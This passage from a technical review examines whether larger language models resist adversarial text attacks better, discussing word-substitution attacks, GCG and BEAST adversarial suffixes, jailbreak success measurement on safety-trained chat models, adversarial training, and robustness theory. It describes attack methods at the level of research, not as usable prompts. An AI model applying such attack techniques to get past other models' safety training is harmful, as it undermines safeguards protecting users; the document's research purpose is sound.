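Under TextFooler, all four models are within two points of each other. Under TextBugger, the weaker attack here (it averaged 43 queries against BGE-M3, compared with TextFooler's 91), they differ by up to eleven points. Neither column isolates the effect of size, because the models also differ in pretraining. But someone who ran only TextFooler would have seen almost no difference to explain. Howe and colleagues avoid this problem by adjusting attack strength for each task so that success rates don't cluster near 0% or 100%.

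Researchers also have to decide whether an equal attack budget means equal rounds or equal computation. Howe and colleagues' main attack, GCG, adds a string of ten tokens to the text and uses the gradient to improve it over many rounds. One round against a model with 14 billion parameters takes about 28 times as much computation as one against a model with 0.5 billion. If the attack breaks both models after 100 rounds, they are equally robust per round, but breaking the larger one takes about 28 times as much computation. The results for Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, were close to this. The attack needed similar numbers of rounds for models of different sizes, but it always took more computation to attack the larger ones.

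The right way to measure an attacker's effort depends on the attacker. Computation matters to someone who has downloaded the weights, while the number of queries matters more to someone attacking a hosted service. Howe and colleagues also express the attacker's computation as a fraction of the computation used to pretrain the model, which puts models of very different sizes on one scale.

With chat models, the budget often hides in the definition of success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 chat model, in which one method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and GCG on 31%. For GCG, the researchers had generated one answer per request. For the other method they had generated 392 and picked the most harmful. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each try, the chance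 of at least one success in 392 tries is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each of 160 requests 50 times to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, without any jailbreak and at a high sampling temperature so that the answers varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In the study that supplied the requests, a single try had worked on 31%. Small models take less compute to sample, so a researcher on a fixed budget might well try them more often than large ones, and that alone could make them look easier to jailbreak.

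### Borrowed attacks

A transfer attack can also make a model look safer than it is. Raina and colleagues generated TextFooler examples against the normal DeBERTa and tested them on a version that adversarial training had made overconfident. That version kept 52.5% accuracy, but only 18.4% when they recalibrated it and attacked it directly.

Here the two models shared an architecture and a pretrained starting point, yet examples borrowed from one still missed most of the other's weakness. If researchers develop their examples on a small model because querying it takes less compute, and then test them on a large one, the large model may look robust only because it differs from the small one. The same bias would favour the small model if the examples came from the large one.

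### Training the same model twice

Two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed produce different classifiers, because the seed sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training texts. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten runs of RoBERTa on one dataset had an average accuracy of 69.7%, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. On another dataset, the standard deviation was only 2.2 points. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the standard deviation over five seeds was about 0.3 points on a question-matching task but 4.3 on a task similar to SNLI.

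Those figures are for clean accuracy. Robustness can vary much more. In Raina and colleagues' tests, one adversarially trained DeBERTa averaged 50.6% accuracy under a synonym attack, with a spread of 21 points across runs, although its clean accuracy barely changed. Most of the spread came from differences in confidence, and recalibration reduced it to about two points. The ordinary DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler had a spread of only half a point.

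Attacking more texts doesn't reduce the variation between training seeds, because every text tests the same trained copy of the model. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points for both models, the difference between one run of a small model and one run of a large model has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points. Gaps of up to about 8 points are then unsurprising even if the models are equally robust on average. Averaging five runs of each model lowers the standard deviation of the difference to 1.9 points. Gaps of two or three points, like those between BERT and DistilBERT, mean little without this kind of repetition.

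Even a steady result may depend on the laboratory. Both Raina and colleagues and Wang and Lin fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes and ran TextFooler from the TextAttack library with its default settings. These are the after-attack accuracies:

| | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | 21.0% | 17.0% | 17.8% |
| Wang and Lin | 3.9% | 6.8% | 9.9% |

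BERT, the smallest of the three models in Wang and Lin's list, is the most robust in one row and the least robust in the other. Its clean accuracy was almost identical in the two studies (85.1% and 85.6%), and Raina and colleagues' results varied by less than a point between seeds. The fine-tuning recipes differed somewhat, and the software versions may have too. Whatever the cause, it affected the results more than the choice of model did, so comparing a small model from one paper with a large model from another is almost useless.

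### How many texts are enough?

The usual standard is 80% power, which means that if a difference of a given size really exists, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. For attack success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of attacked texts needed per model is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², from the normal distribution's cut-offs for 5% significance and 80% power. To tell 50% from 60%:

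n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

The formula gives 36 texts per model for distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 80%, but about 40 is safer because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are small. Vitorino and colleagues may have used ten texts per model, which would give at most a one-in-three chance of detecting even that 30-point gap.

Small gaps need large samples to detect, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample required. Distinguishing 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 texts per model. Detecting the gap between BERT and DistilBERT under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes, 92.5% against 94.9%, would take about 1,600, but the test set has only 1,066.

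These numbers count only attacked texts, not texts the model misclassified beforehand. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy needs 428 test texts to supply 385 for the attack, and one with 48% needs 802.

Testing both models on the same texts makes a difference between them easier to detect. The comparison then depends only on the texts where the attack succeeds against one model but not the other. If this happens on 20% of texts, about 155 texts in total are enough to detect a ten-point difference in attack success rate.

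### What a fair test of size needs

- Models that differ in parameter count and as little else as possible, with the same pretraining text, tokeniser and architecture. Pythia, an open family of ten language models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, comes close. Two sizes aren't enough to show a trend, and Howe and colleagues consider even three too few.
- Competent fine-tuning at every size. The best learning rate for a small model may be a poor one for a large model, so researchers should tune it separately for each and confirm that clean accuracy is where it ought to be.
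- At least three seeds per size, and more if the gap is small. The results should show the spread as well as the average.
- A fresh attack on each model, after recalibration, using more than one kind of attack. A person should check that the altered texts still deserve their original labels.
- Success rates at several budgets, counted both in queries and in computation.
- Clean accuracy, after-attack accuracy and attack success rate side by side, with the success rate also computed on the texts that all the models got right.
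- A sample size chosen in advance for the smallest gap that would matter.
- For chat models, the same number of tries per request, and a check that whoever or whatever judges the answers is equally accurate for small and large models.

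## What happens when size changes within one model family?

BERT and DistilBERT differ in depth, computation and training method as well as parameter count, so a difference in their robustness is weak evidence about the effect of size. Comparing models within one family removes most of these confounders, because the developer trains several sizes on the same text with the same tokeniser and basic design. This is the closest anyone can get to changing size alone.

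Comparing models within one family still does not fully isolate the effect of parameter count. Larger models are usually both deeper and wider, and if every model is trained on the same text, the small ones see far more of it per parameter. Each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is more than 21,000 per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. In other families, the amount of training text can also differ between models. Alibaba has not published the amount for each Qwen2.5 model, but Howe and colleagues estimate 18 trillion tokens for the smallest and 10.5 trillion for each of the others.

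### A test across three orders of magnitude

Howe and colleagues (ICML 2025) ran the most thorough test of this kind. They turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models into classifiers by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that scores two labels. This removes some weights, so the Pythia classifiers are smaller than the original models, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, a factor of about 1,500. The Qwen2.5 models range from 0.5 to 14 billion, a factor of 28.

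Every classifier trained for three passes over 20,000 labelled examples. There were six tasks:

- **Spam:** is this email spam?
- **IMDB:** is this film review positive?
- **Helpful** and **Harmless** (two tasks): in which of two conversations does an AI assistant behave more helpfully, or less harmfully?
- **PasswordMatch:** are these two passwords the same?
- **WordLength:** is the first word longer than the second?

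Qwen2.5 was tested on only the first four tasks. The Helpful and Harmless results deserve less weight because the models were not good at these tasks. On Helpful, the smallest and largest Pythia models both had a clean accuracy of about 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

All three attacks add meaningless text to the input instead of replacing words in it. RandomToken tries random strings of ten tokens one after another. GCG, the white-box attack described earlier, uses the gradient to improve its ten tokens. BEAST needs only the model's outputs and builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. A reader would notice the added text at once, but it rarely changes which answer is correct. For example, an email offering cheap life insurance is still spam if ten random tokens are added to the end.

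Howe and colleagues measured each attack's success rate, counting only the examples that the model had answered correctly before the attack, and took the median over at least three training runs. One weakness is that they used the same learning-rate schedule at every size instead of tuning it for each.

### The gain from size depends on the task

On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on WordLength.

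The link between size and robustness was even weaker in Qwen2.5. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and Helpful showed no clear trend. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes and suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pretraining set, much of it written by larger models, also contributed.

Results for word-substitution attacks are similarly mixed. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested two older families, Google's T5 and Meta's OPT, along with two sizes of Llama. The attack uses the gradient to find influential words and replaces them with similar ones. The table gives attack success rates.

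| Task | T5 60M | T5 220M | T5 770M | T5 3B | T5 11B | OPT 125M | OPT 1.3B | OPT 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (topics) | 60% | 58% | 25% | 13% | 11% | 28% | 28% | 20% |
| AG News (topics) | 58% | 41% | 29% | 21% | 8% | 26% | 28% | 18% |
| IMDB (long reviews) | 85% | 95% | 83% | 64% | 48% | 23% | 19% | 15% |
| SST-2 (short reviews) | 73% | 86% | 94% | 84% | 77% | 16% | 13% | 19% |
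| MRPC (same meaning?) | 96% | 92% | 78% | 87% | 92% | 22% | 15% | 12% |

Two of the T5-11B figures are corrections. The paper's main IMDB table gives 66%, but that row is identical to the Flan-T5-11B row in a later table, which lists T5-11B at 48%. For AG News the paper gives 15%, but its accuracies before and after the attack (92.1% and 84.7%) imply 8%.

The most striking result is on DBpedia, where the model sorts short encyclopedia texts by topic. The attack success rate against T5 fell from 60% to 11% as the model grew. Against OPT, it stayed near 28% from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and fell only in larger models. From DBpedia alone, a reader might conclude that greater size makes T5 much more robust but does little for OPT.

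The other rows don't support that. On SST-2, T5 became easier to attack up to 770 million parameters and then harder again, though the largest model was still slightly easier to attack than the smallest. MRPC showed the opposite pattern. Yang and colleagues suggest that a larger model's gradient may point more precisely to the words that matter, which would help the attacker.

Another problem with the MRPC figures is that the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and replacing words in both can change the correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, "a new culvert" became "a nouvelle drains" in one sentence and "a newer septic" in the other, so a model that no longer judges the two sentences equivalent may be correct.

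IMDB is the only task on which every family was harder to attack at its largest size than at its smallest. This was true of Pythia, Qwen2.5, T5 and OPT, under quite different attacks. It was also true of Flan-T5, a version of T5 with extra training on following instructions, where the attack success rate fell with each increase in size, from 90% to 66%. Film reviews like IMDB's are among the most popular tests of robustness, so the literature may overstate how much size helps on other tasks.

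### Neighbouring sizes are a poor guide

In the T5 and OPT families, the largest model was harder to attack than the smallest in eight of ten cases, and both exceptions were on SST-2. But when neighbouring sizes were compared, the larger model was harder to attack in only 34 of 45 cases. A study that compared two neighbouring sizes on one task would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about a quarter of the time. The comparison between the two Llama models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, was inconclusive. The larger was more robust on two tasks and the smaller on three, never by more than four points.

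Many comparisons in this field involve pairs of models that are fairly close in size. BERT-base has only 1.7 times as many parameters as DistilBERT, and BERT-large has about three times as many as BERT-base. In the T5 family, each model has three to four times as many parameters as the next smaller one.

Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, tested pairs of this sort on three tasks: detecting hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They ran TextFooler and A2T, a white-box attack that also swaps in synonyms. Averaged over tasks and attacks, the success rate was 47% for BERT-base and 49% for BERT-large, and 41% for both sizes of RoBERTa. For GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, it was 44%, 41% and 44% at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. (The paper's text says that the rate fell with size for BERT, but its table has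 it rising.)

A difference appeared when the models had an extra stage of training. Normally each model learned its task from 600 examples. In the second version it first trained on 12,000 examples of a different kind of bias and then on the 600. This usually made the models easier to attack, but the larger ones suffered less. On gender bias, the success rate against BERT-base rose from 44% to 56%, and against BERT-large only from 49% to 51%. These are the averages over all three tasks:

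| Model | Parameters | Target task only | With the extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110M | 47% | 53% |
| BERT-large | 340M | 49% | 51% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | 41% | 49% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 41% | 45% |
| GPT-2 | 117M | 44% | 49% |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 41% | 45% |
| GPT-2 large | 762M | 44% | 45% |

In the last column, the models within each family rank in order of size, but the gaps are only a few points and the individual runs were uneven. On political bias, the extra training stage raised the attack success rate against RoBERTa-large from 36% to 47%. The ordering is therefore only weak evidence that larger models keep more of their robustness through successive rounds of training.

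### Small BERTs and missing baselines

*Deceiving Question-Answering Models* compared BERT-large with three of Google's miniature versions of BERT. The four models had between 2 and 24 layers. They were tested on SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage, and the attack changed about five words of the passage. The average F1 score after the attack, which gives credit for partly correct answers, rose steadily with model size, from 5.7 for the smallest to 7.2 for the largest.

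The trend is regular but tiny, and it may not reflect robustness. Li, Ni and colleagues, who designed the attack, don't report the miniatures' scores on unmodified passages. Suppose the 2-layer model had answered 40% of the questions exactly right beforehand and the 24-layer model 84%. Their scores fell to 11.8% and 14.3%, so the attack would have broken 70% of the small model's correct answers and 83% of the large one's, and the small model would be more robust.

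Two other problems suggest that the table is unreliable. An exact answer earns a full F1 score, so average F1 can't be lower than the share of exact answers. In this table, it is lower for every model. The results for the 8-layer "medium" model are also identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for the 12-layer BERT-base.

### The family can matter more than the size

The smallest OPT model in the table has about 90 times fewer parameters than T5-11B, but it was far harder to attack on IMDB, SST-2 and MRPC. On SST-2, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against the OPT model and 77% of the time against T5-11B. T5-11B did better on the two topic tasks. Parameter count alone would not have predicted which of the two models was safer.

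Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture. OPT and Llama have only a decoder, which processes text from left to right and predicts what comes next, whereas T5 also has an encoder. But the attack may not have tested the families equally hard. On DBpedia, it replaced 12% to 17% of the words for T5 but only 3% to 6% for OPT.

The size trend also depends on how a model gives its answer. OPT normally writes its label as a word. When Yang and colleagues gave it a classifier's output layer instead, the attack's success rate on IMDB rose from 23% to 32% for the smallest model but only from 15% to 16% for the largest. The gap between them roughly doubled, although the pretrained models were the same. The attack's method of choosing replacements probably works better when there are only two scores to compare.

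Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, found another case in which a small model held up well. They tested classifiers that detect misinformation, using eight attacks on four tasks: spotting heavily partisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. Their four classifiers were a recurrent network with about 1 million parameters, BERT-base, and two sizes of Google's Gemma, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. (Their table lists BERT at 340 million, the figure for BERT-large, but they used the base version.)

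They scored each attack by multiplying three numbers. The first is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 if it didn't, and the other two measure how much of the original meaning and spelling survived. An attack that badly damages the text therefore scores low even if it fools the classifier every time. On the false-claims task, for example, BERT-Attack changed 83% of decisions, and the altered texts averaged 0.72 for meaning and 0.95 for spelling, which gives 0.83 × 0.72 × 0.95 ≈ 0.57.

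The recurrent network, the smallest model, was clearly the easiest to attack. But among the three pretrained models, the smallest, BERT, was the most robust on all four tasks except partisan news. On false claims, the best attack scored 27% higher against Gemma 7B than against BERT. Within the Gemma family, the 2B model was less vulnerable than the 7B model on false claims and rumours, but not on the other two tasks.

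Turbal and colleagues also found Gemma 2B easier to attack than BERT, with average attack success rates of 56% and 47%. In both studies, BERT was fine-tuned in the ordinary way, which adjusts every weight, while Gemma was fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This difference may not explain much of the gap, because Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three T5 and OPT models both ways and found that the success rates on IMDB differed by less than half a point. Gemma's weakness more likely comes from its architecture or pretraining, or from some mismatch between those and the tasks.

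### The gain from size also depends on the attack

Attack success rises with effort, but it can rise faster against some models than others. With κ for the attacker's computation (as a fraction of pretraining computation) and ρ for the attack's probability of success, Howe and colleagues fitted straight lines of this form:

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀ κ + b

The odds of success are ρ / (1 − ρ), and doubling the computation κ multiplies them by 2ᵃ, so a lower slope a is better for the defender. For example, if an attack works half the time, its odds are 1. With a = 1, doubling the computation raises the odds to 2 and the success rate to 67%. With a = 0.5, the odds rise to 1.41 and the success rate only to 59%.

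With GCG, larger Pythia models generally had lower slopes on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, but size hardly mattered on the two artificial tasks, PasswordMatch and WordLength. With BEAST, the trend on Spam reversed, and extra effort helped the attacker more against larger models in both Pythia and Qwen2.5. With RandomToken, larger models had lower slopes on PasswordMatch but higher ones on WordLength. Size can therefore help or hurt the same classifiers, depending on how the attacker searches.

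The choice of target also matters. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025), Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues used BAE, the word-replacement attack described earlier, to alter 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They aimed the attack at the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and its accuracy fell by 17 points. On the same altered questions, the 3-billion version lost 8 points and the 1-billion version lost 3. Dubrovsky and colleagues suggest that larger models may be disproportionately sensitive to some changes.

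But the search had targeted only the largest model, so the smaller ones faced only a transfer attack. When the attack targeted the 3-billion-parameter model directly, that model's accuracy also fell by 17 points. It had started from a lower accuracy (59% against 69%), so the attack's success rate was 29%, compared with 25% for the 11-billion-parameter model. With 285 questions, that difference is too small to mean much. In another version of the experiment, the search accepted only changes that fooled the target and left the other models' answers correct, so the results could only show the target as more vulnerable than the others.

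The paper's Qwen2 comparison is no better evidence. It lists a loss of only 5 points for Qwen2-7B under a direct attack, but elsewhere the paper gives the same figure for an attack aimed at a Llama model. When the attack targeted Qwen2-7B itself, the model lost 22 points.

Larger models have a more consistent advantage against random typos, which involve no search. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), a 10% typo rate reduced the performance of the small Gemma models by 9.9% and that of the large ones by 3.7%. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on altered French texts and also found that larger models lost less accuracy when the changes were heavy.

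The larger models' probabilities, however, did not hold up better. Qwen3-32B lost less accuracy than Qwen3-14B, but the quality of its probability estimates fell further. This could matter against a search like TextFooler's, since a larger model may withstand random typos and still produce probabilities that guide a determined attacker.

### Adversarial training

The classifiers described so far had no defence. Howe and colleagues also gave theirs adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked examples so that it learns to resist them. (For Qwen2.5 they went up to 7 billion parameters.) Each round had three steps:

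1. Attack the current version of the model and add 200 of the resulting examples to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 training examples from the pool and from ordinary labelled texts. Recent examples, and those that the model finds hardest, have a better chance of selection.
3. Train on the mixture, then start again with a slightly stronger attack.

Each round must use new attacks against the current model, because otherwise the model would only learn to resist strings that had fooled an earlier version.

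The defence worked at every size. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and with more training it fell below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they still needed more computation. Processing one example takes about 1,500 times as much arithmetic in the largest Pythia model as in the smallest, and the saving in examples was much smaller. A larger model would therefore suit a developer who has plenty of computing power but few attacked examples.

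Part of the large models' advantage seems to come from starting out more robust. Where they were more robust than smaller models before adversarial training, they remained so, but the gap did not widen. If two models improve at the same rate, the one that starts out more robust reaches a given level of robustness in fewer rounds.

### Defending against a different attack

A defence is of limited use if it only works against the attack used in training. Howe and colleagues tried several changes:

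| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | BEAST | Robustness carried over at every size, with no advantage for large models |
| RandomToken | GCG | Small models gained more, with success falling from above 95% to below 75% |
| GCG, junk at the end | GCG, junk 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stalled |
| GCG, junk at the end | GCG, junk at the start | No size was reliably robust |

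Howe and colleagues suspect that small models gained more from RandomToken because seeing some random tokens was enough to correct their crudest mistakes, while larger models no longer made those mistakes and needed harder examples.

Larger models adapted better when the junk text moved from the end closer to the middle, but this depended on the task. On Spam, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with about 0.5 billion parameters also coped with the change, but on the harder Harmless task the Qwen2.5 model of that size did not. The test with junk text at the start used only one training run per model because it took so much computation.

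### Who gains more from extra computation?

Howe and colleagues compared how much attackers and defenders benefit from more computing power. For each model, they plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one input against the computation the defender has used for adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a slope of 1 would mean that if the defender doubles its computation, the attacker must double its own to keep the same chance of success.

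Every slope was below 1, which favours the attacker. With a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender doubles the training budget, the attacker needs only 2⁰·⁵ ≈ 1.41 times the original attack budget to keep up. The slopes were lower still when the attacker used a method or position that the training had not covered.

At any given amount of adversarial training, attacking a larger model took more computation. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, sufficiently large models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. This conclusion extrapolates a long way from classifiers with at most 11.6 billion parameters, and it assumes that attackers do not find more efficient methods in the meantime.

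The comparison also leaves out how often each side has to use compute. The defender trains the model once, which protects every later input, while the attacker has to run a new attack for each text. A spammer who needs to get a million emails past a filter therefore has to run far more attacks than someone who needs a chat model to answer a single question.

### Size after safety training

Howe and colleagues found the steadiest trend in Qwen2.5's chat versions, where the attack success rate fell with each increase in size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Safety training teaches these models to refuse harmful requests. The researchers attacked them with GCG on StrongREJECT, a collection of such requests, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each attack had produced an answer.

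The results count only requests that each model had refused before the attack. The smallest model refused 56% of the original requests and the largest 98%. This should have made the smallest model look more robust, since it was tested only on the requests it was most inclined to refuse, but it was still the easiest to attack.

Howe and colleagues believe that safety training explains the trend, because larger models learn more from each example. That is plausible, but their adversarial training results only partly support it, since the large classifiers kept their lead but did not extend it. The chat models also had a different task from the classifiers, and Alibaba may not have given every size the same safety training. A cleaner test would be to attack models of each size before and after identical safety training.

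The effect of size also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters by how much an attacker gains per unit of computation. Across that range, the gain fell by a factor of 19.7 for GCG but only 2.6 for JailBroken, another jailbreak method.

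## Is there a theoretical reason for larger models to be harder to attack?

Larger models were harder to attack on film reviews, but not reliably on other tasks. A good theory could show whether the film-review results reflect a general rule. Existing theories differ on whether size should make a model harder to attack. Most come from work on images or simplified models, so it is uncertain how far they apply to text.

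### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) gave the best argument that size helps robustness. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, they proved that a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all.

Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. It is the smallest L for which

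|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where the double bars stand for straight-line distance. Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 0.8, and any score above zero means "positive". If L = 2, an attacker has to move the input by at least 0.4 to change the label. If L = 20, a move of 0.04 might be enough. A small L guarantees some robustness, while a large L only makes fragility possible.

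The theorem concerns n training examples, each with d input numbers and a label between −1 and 1. The labels contain some noise, as when annotators mislabel a few reviews. If a model with p parameters fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, then with high probability

L ≥ (a constant) × √(nd/p)

ignoring logarithmic factors. About n parameters are generally enough to fit n examples, but L must then be at least of order √d. Keeping L near 1 takes about nd parameters.

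The proof needs three assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters aren't astronomically large. (Otherwise a single number with enough digits could encode any function.)
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere behave this way.
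- The labels are noisy, and the model fits some of the noise. Without noise, a small, smooth model might fit the data perfectly.

The intuition comes from counting. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L and give the examples random labels of +1 and −1. Because the function is nearly constant almost everywhere, it is very unlikely to be near +1 on half the examples and near −1 on the rest. The probability is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so the chance that at least one of them fits is at most about

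e^(p − nd/L²)

This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

Bubeck and Sellke also show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough, because a model can store each example's d numbers and its label, and put a smooth bump at each stored point.

### The law applied to BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT

SST-2 has n = 67,349 training examples, and BERT-base represents each token with d = 768 numbers, so nd is about 51.7 million. For BERT-base, √(51.7/110) ≈ 0.7.

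| Model | Parameters | d = 40 | d = 768 | d = 15,360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110M | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| DistilBERT | 66M | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| ALBERT-base | 12M | 0.5 | 2.1 | 9.3 |

ALBERT-base gets the highest figure because a shared weight counts only once under the law, however many times the model uses it. Bubeck and Sellke show that distillation doesn't avoid the law either, since a student's own parameter count sets its bound, apart from a logarithmic factor in the teacher's size.

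If these floors predicted real vulnerability, ALBERT-base would be much easier to attack than BERT-base, and DistilBERT slightly easier. The tests by Yang, Dan and colleagues fit the prediction for DistilBERT but not for ALBERT.

### Why the law predicts little here

The table leaves out the constants, which depend on the noise and the data and are mostly unknown, and it also leaves out a logarithm. For an ordinary 12-layer feed-forward network of BERT-base's size, the simplest version of that logarithm is above 200, which alone would cut 0.7 to below 0.05. Even uncorrected, a lower bound of 0.7 gives no information, because the Lipschitz constant must already be at least 1. Two points on a sphere of radius 1 are at most 2 apart, so any function that outputs +1 at one and −1 at the other has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2/2 = 1.

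The right value of d is also unclear. A 20-token review enters BERT as 20 × 768 = 15,360 numbers, but real texts fill only a small part of that space. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for an "effective dimension", which is about 40 by one estimate for the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection. Nobody has established the figure for film reviews. Without isoperimetry, the requirement may be much weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that about n parameters, or one per training example, may then be enough for a smooth fit, and ALBERT-base has 178 per SST-2 example.

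The value of n is uncertain too, because these models learn mostly from pretraining on billions of words. The law gives RoBERTa-base almost the same figure as BERT-base, although RoBERTa's pretraining used ten times as much text. Fine-tuning also usually lasts only a few passes, so training may stop before the model fits the noise, in which case the theorem does not apply.

A floor on L also doesn't show that large models come close to it. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) proved that a two-layer network whose first layer is random and frozen stays fragile on high-dimensional data, however many parameters it has. A second simplified network, which approximates ordinary training of both layers, did reach the floor with a suitable activation function. Parameter count alone therefore did not determine whether a network was robust.

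For transformers, the known upper limits on L grow with depth. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) explains that the limit multiplies together one factor per block. If each block could stretch a difference 1.5-fold, six blocks could stretch it 11-fold and twelve blocks 130-fold. By this measure DistilBERT would have the better guarantee, though an upper limit may be far above the true value.

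The Lipschitz constant may be the wrong measure for a classifier. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues point out in *The Price of Robustness* (2026) that rescaling a model's scores changes the constant without changing any label. (Raina and colleagues' temperature trick also worked by rescaling scores.) They instead used the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label, and proved that a classifier that fits noisy data also needs about nd parameters to keep this distance large. In their experiments on small image networks, the distance grew with network width and then levelled off.

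Even this distance is poorly suited to word substitution, because an attacker can't move a little way in an arbitrary direction. TextFooler has to jump from one word's vector to another's. A model could classify a text correctly with either "charming" or "delightful" even if its output changes very steeply between them. A model whose output changes smoothly everywhere could still misclassify the text with "quaint", because that word's vector is far away.

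### A law for transformers

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, derived a law for transformers with one layer and a simplified, linear form of attention. Their model learns in context, meaning that it reads N solved examples in its prompt and then answers a new question without changing its weights. An adversary shifts the kind of task it faces by up to ρ. The added error is at most of order

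ρ√(d/m) + ρ²/√N

where m is the width of each attention head. The shift that a model can tolerate therefore grows at least as fast as √m. The factor √(d/m) rests on an assumption about how sensitivity changes with head width, so the law is only as good as that assumption. It also predicts no difference between BERT-base, BERT-large, DistilBERT and ALBERT-base, which all have heads 64 numbers wide.

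Zhang and colleagues then tested 21 real models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They mislabeled some of the examples in the prompt and recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. Among the Qwen2.5 models, this share rose with size up to 3 billion parameters but was slightly lower at 7 billion (57%, against 60% at 3 billion, with four examples).

Across all 21 models, the tolerated share correlated with clean accuracy at 0.90. Some of that correlation is automatic, since a model that starts below 70% accuracy can't stay above it. The experiment tests resistance to misleading examples, which may have little to do with resistance to synonyms or typos.

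### Robust boundaries take more capacity

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a different argument for size, that robust classification requires a more complicated decision boundary. A robust classifier must correctly label each example and every small alteration of it. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the regions around those points that contain the alterations. A boundary that avoids these regions has to bend more, and a network needs more capacity to represent it.

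In one experiment with adversarial training on images, the attack took repeated gradient steps. Small networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Larger networks fitted the attacked images better.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with these results. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If MNIST's effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law would require one to nine million parameters. That is much closer to the observed model sizes than the classical rule of one parameter per example, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative".

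The capacity argument applies mainly to models that have had adversarial training. Ordinary training doesn't include altered examples, so a simple boundary fits the data as well as a complicated one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that deep networks can represent functions that resist attack, but that standard training doesn't require them to learn such functions.

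Mądry and colleagues reported that, with ordinary training, greater capacity helped models resist attacks that take a single gradient step. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that it helped against gradient-based attacks but not against a stronger attack based on optimisation. Most comparisons of BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT use ordinary fine-tuning, so the capacity argument gives little reason to expect the larger model to be more robust. Howe and colleagues did use adversarial training, and it made even their smallest classifiers more robust.

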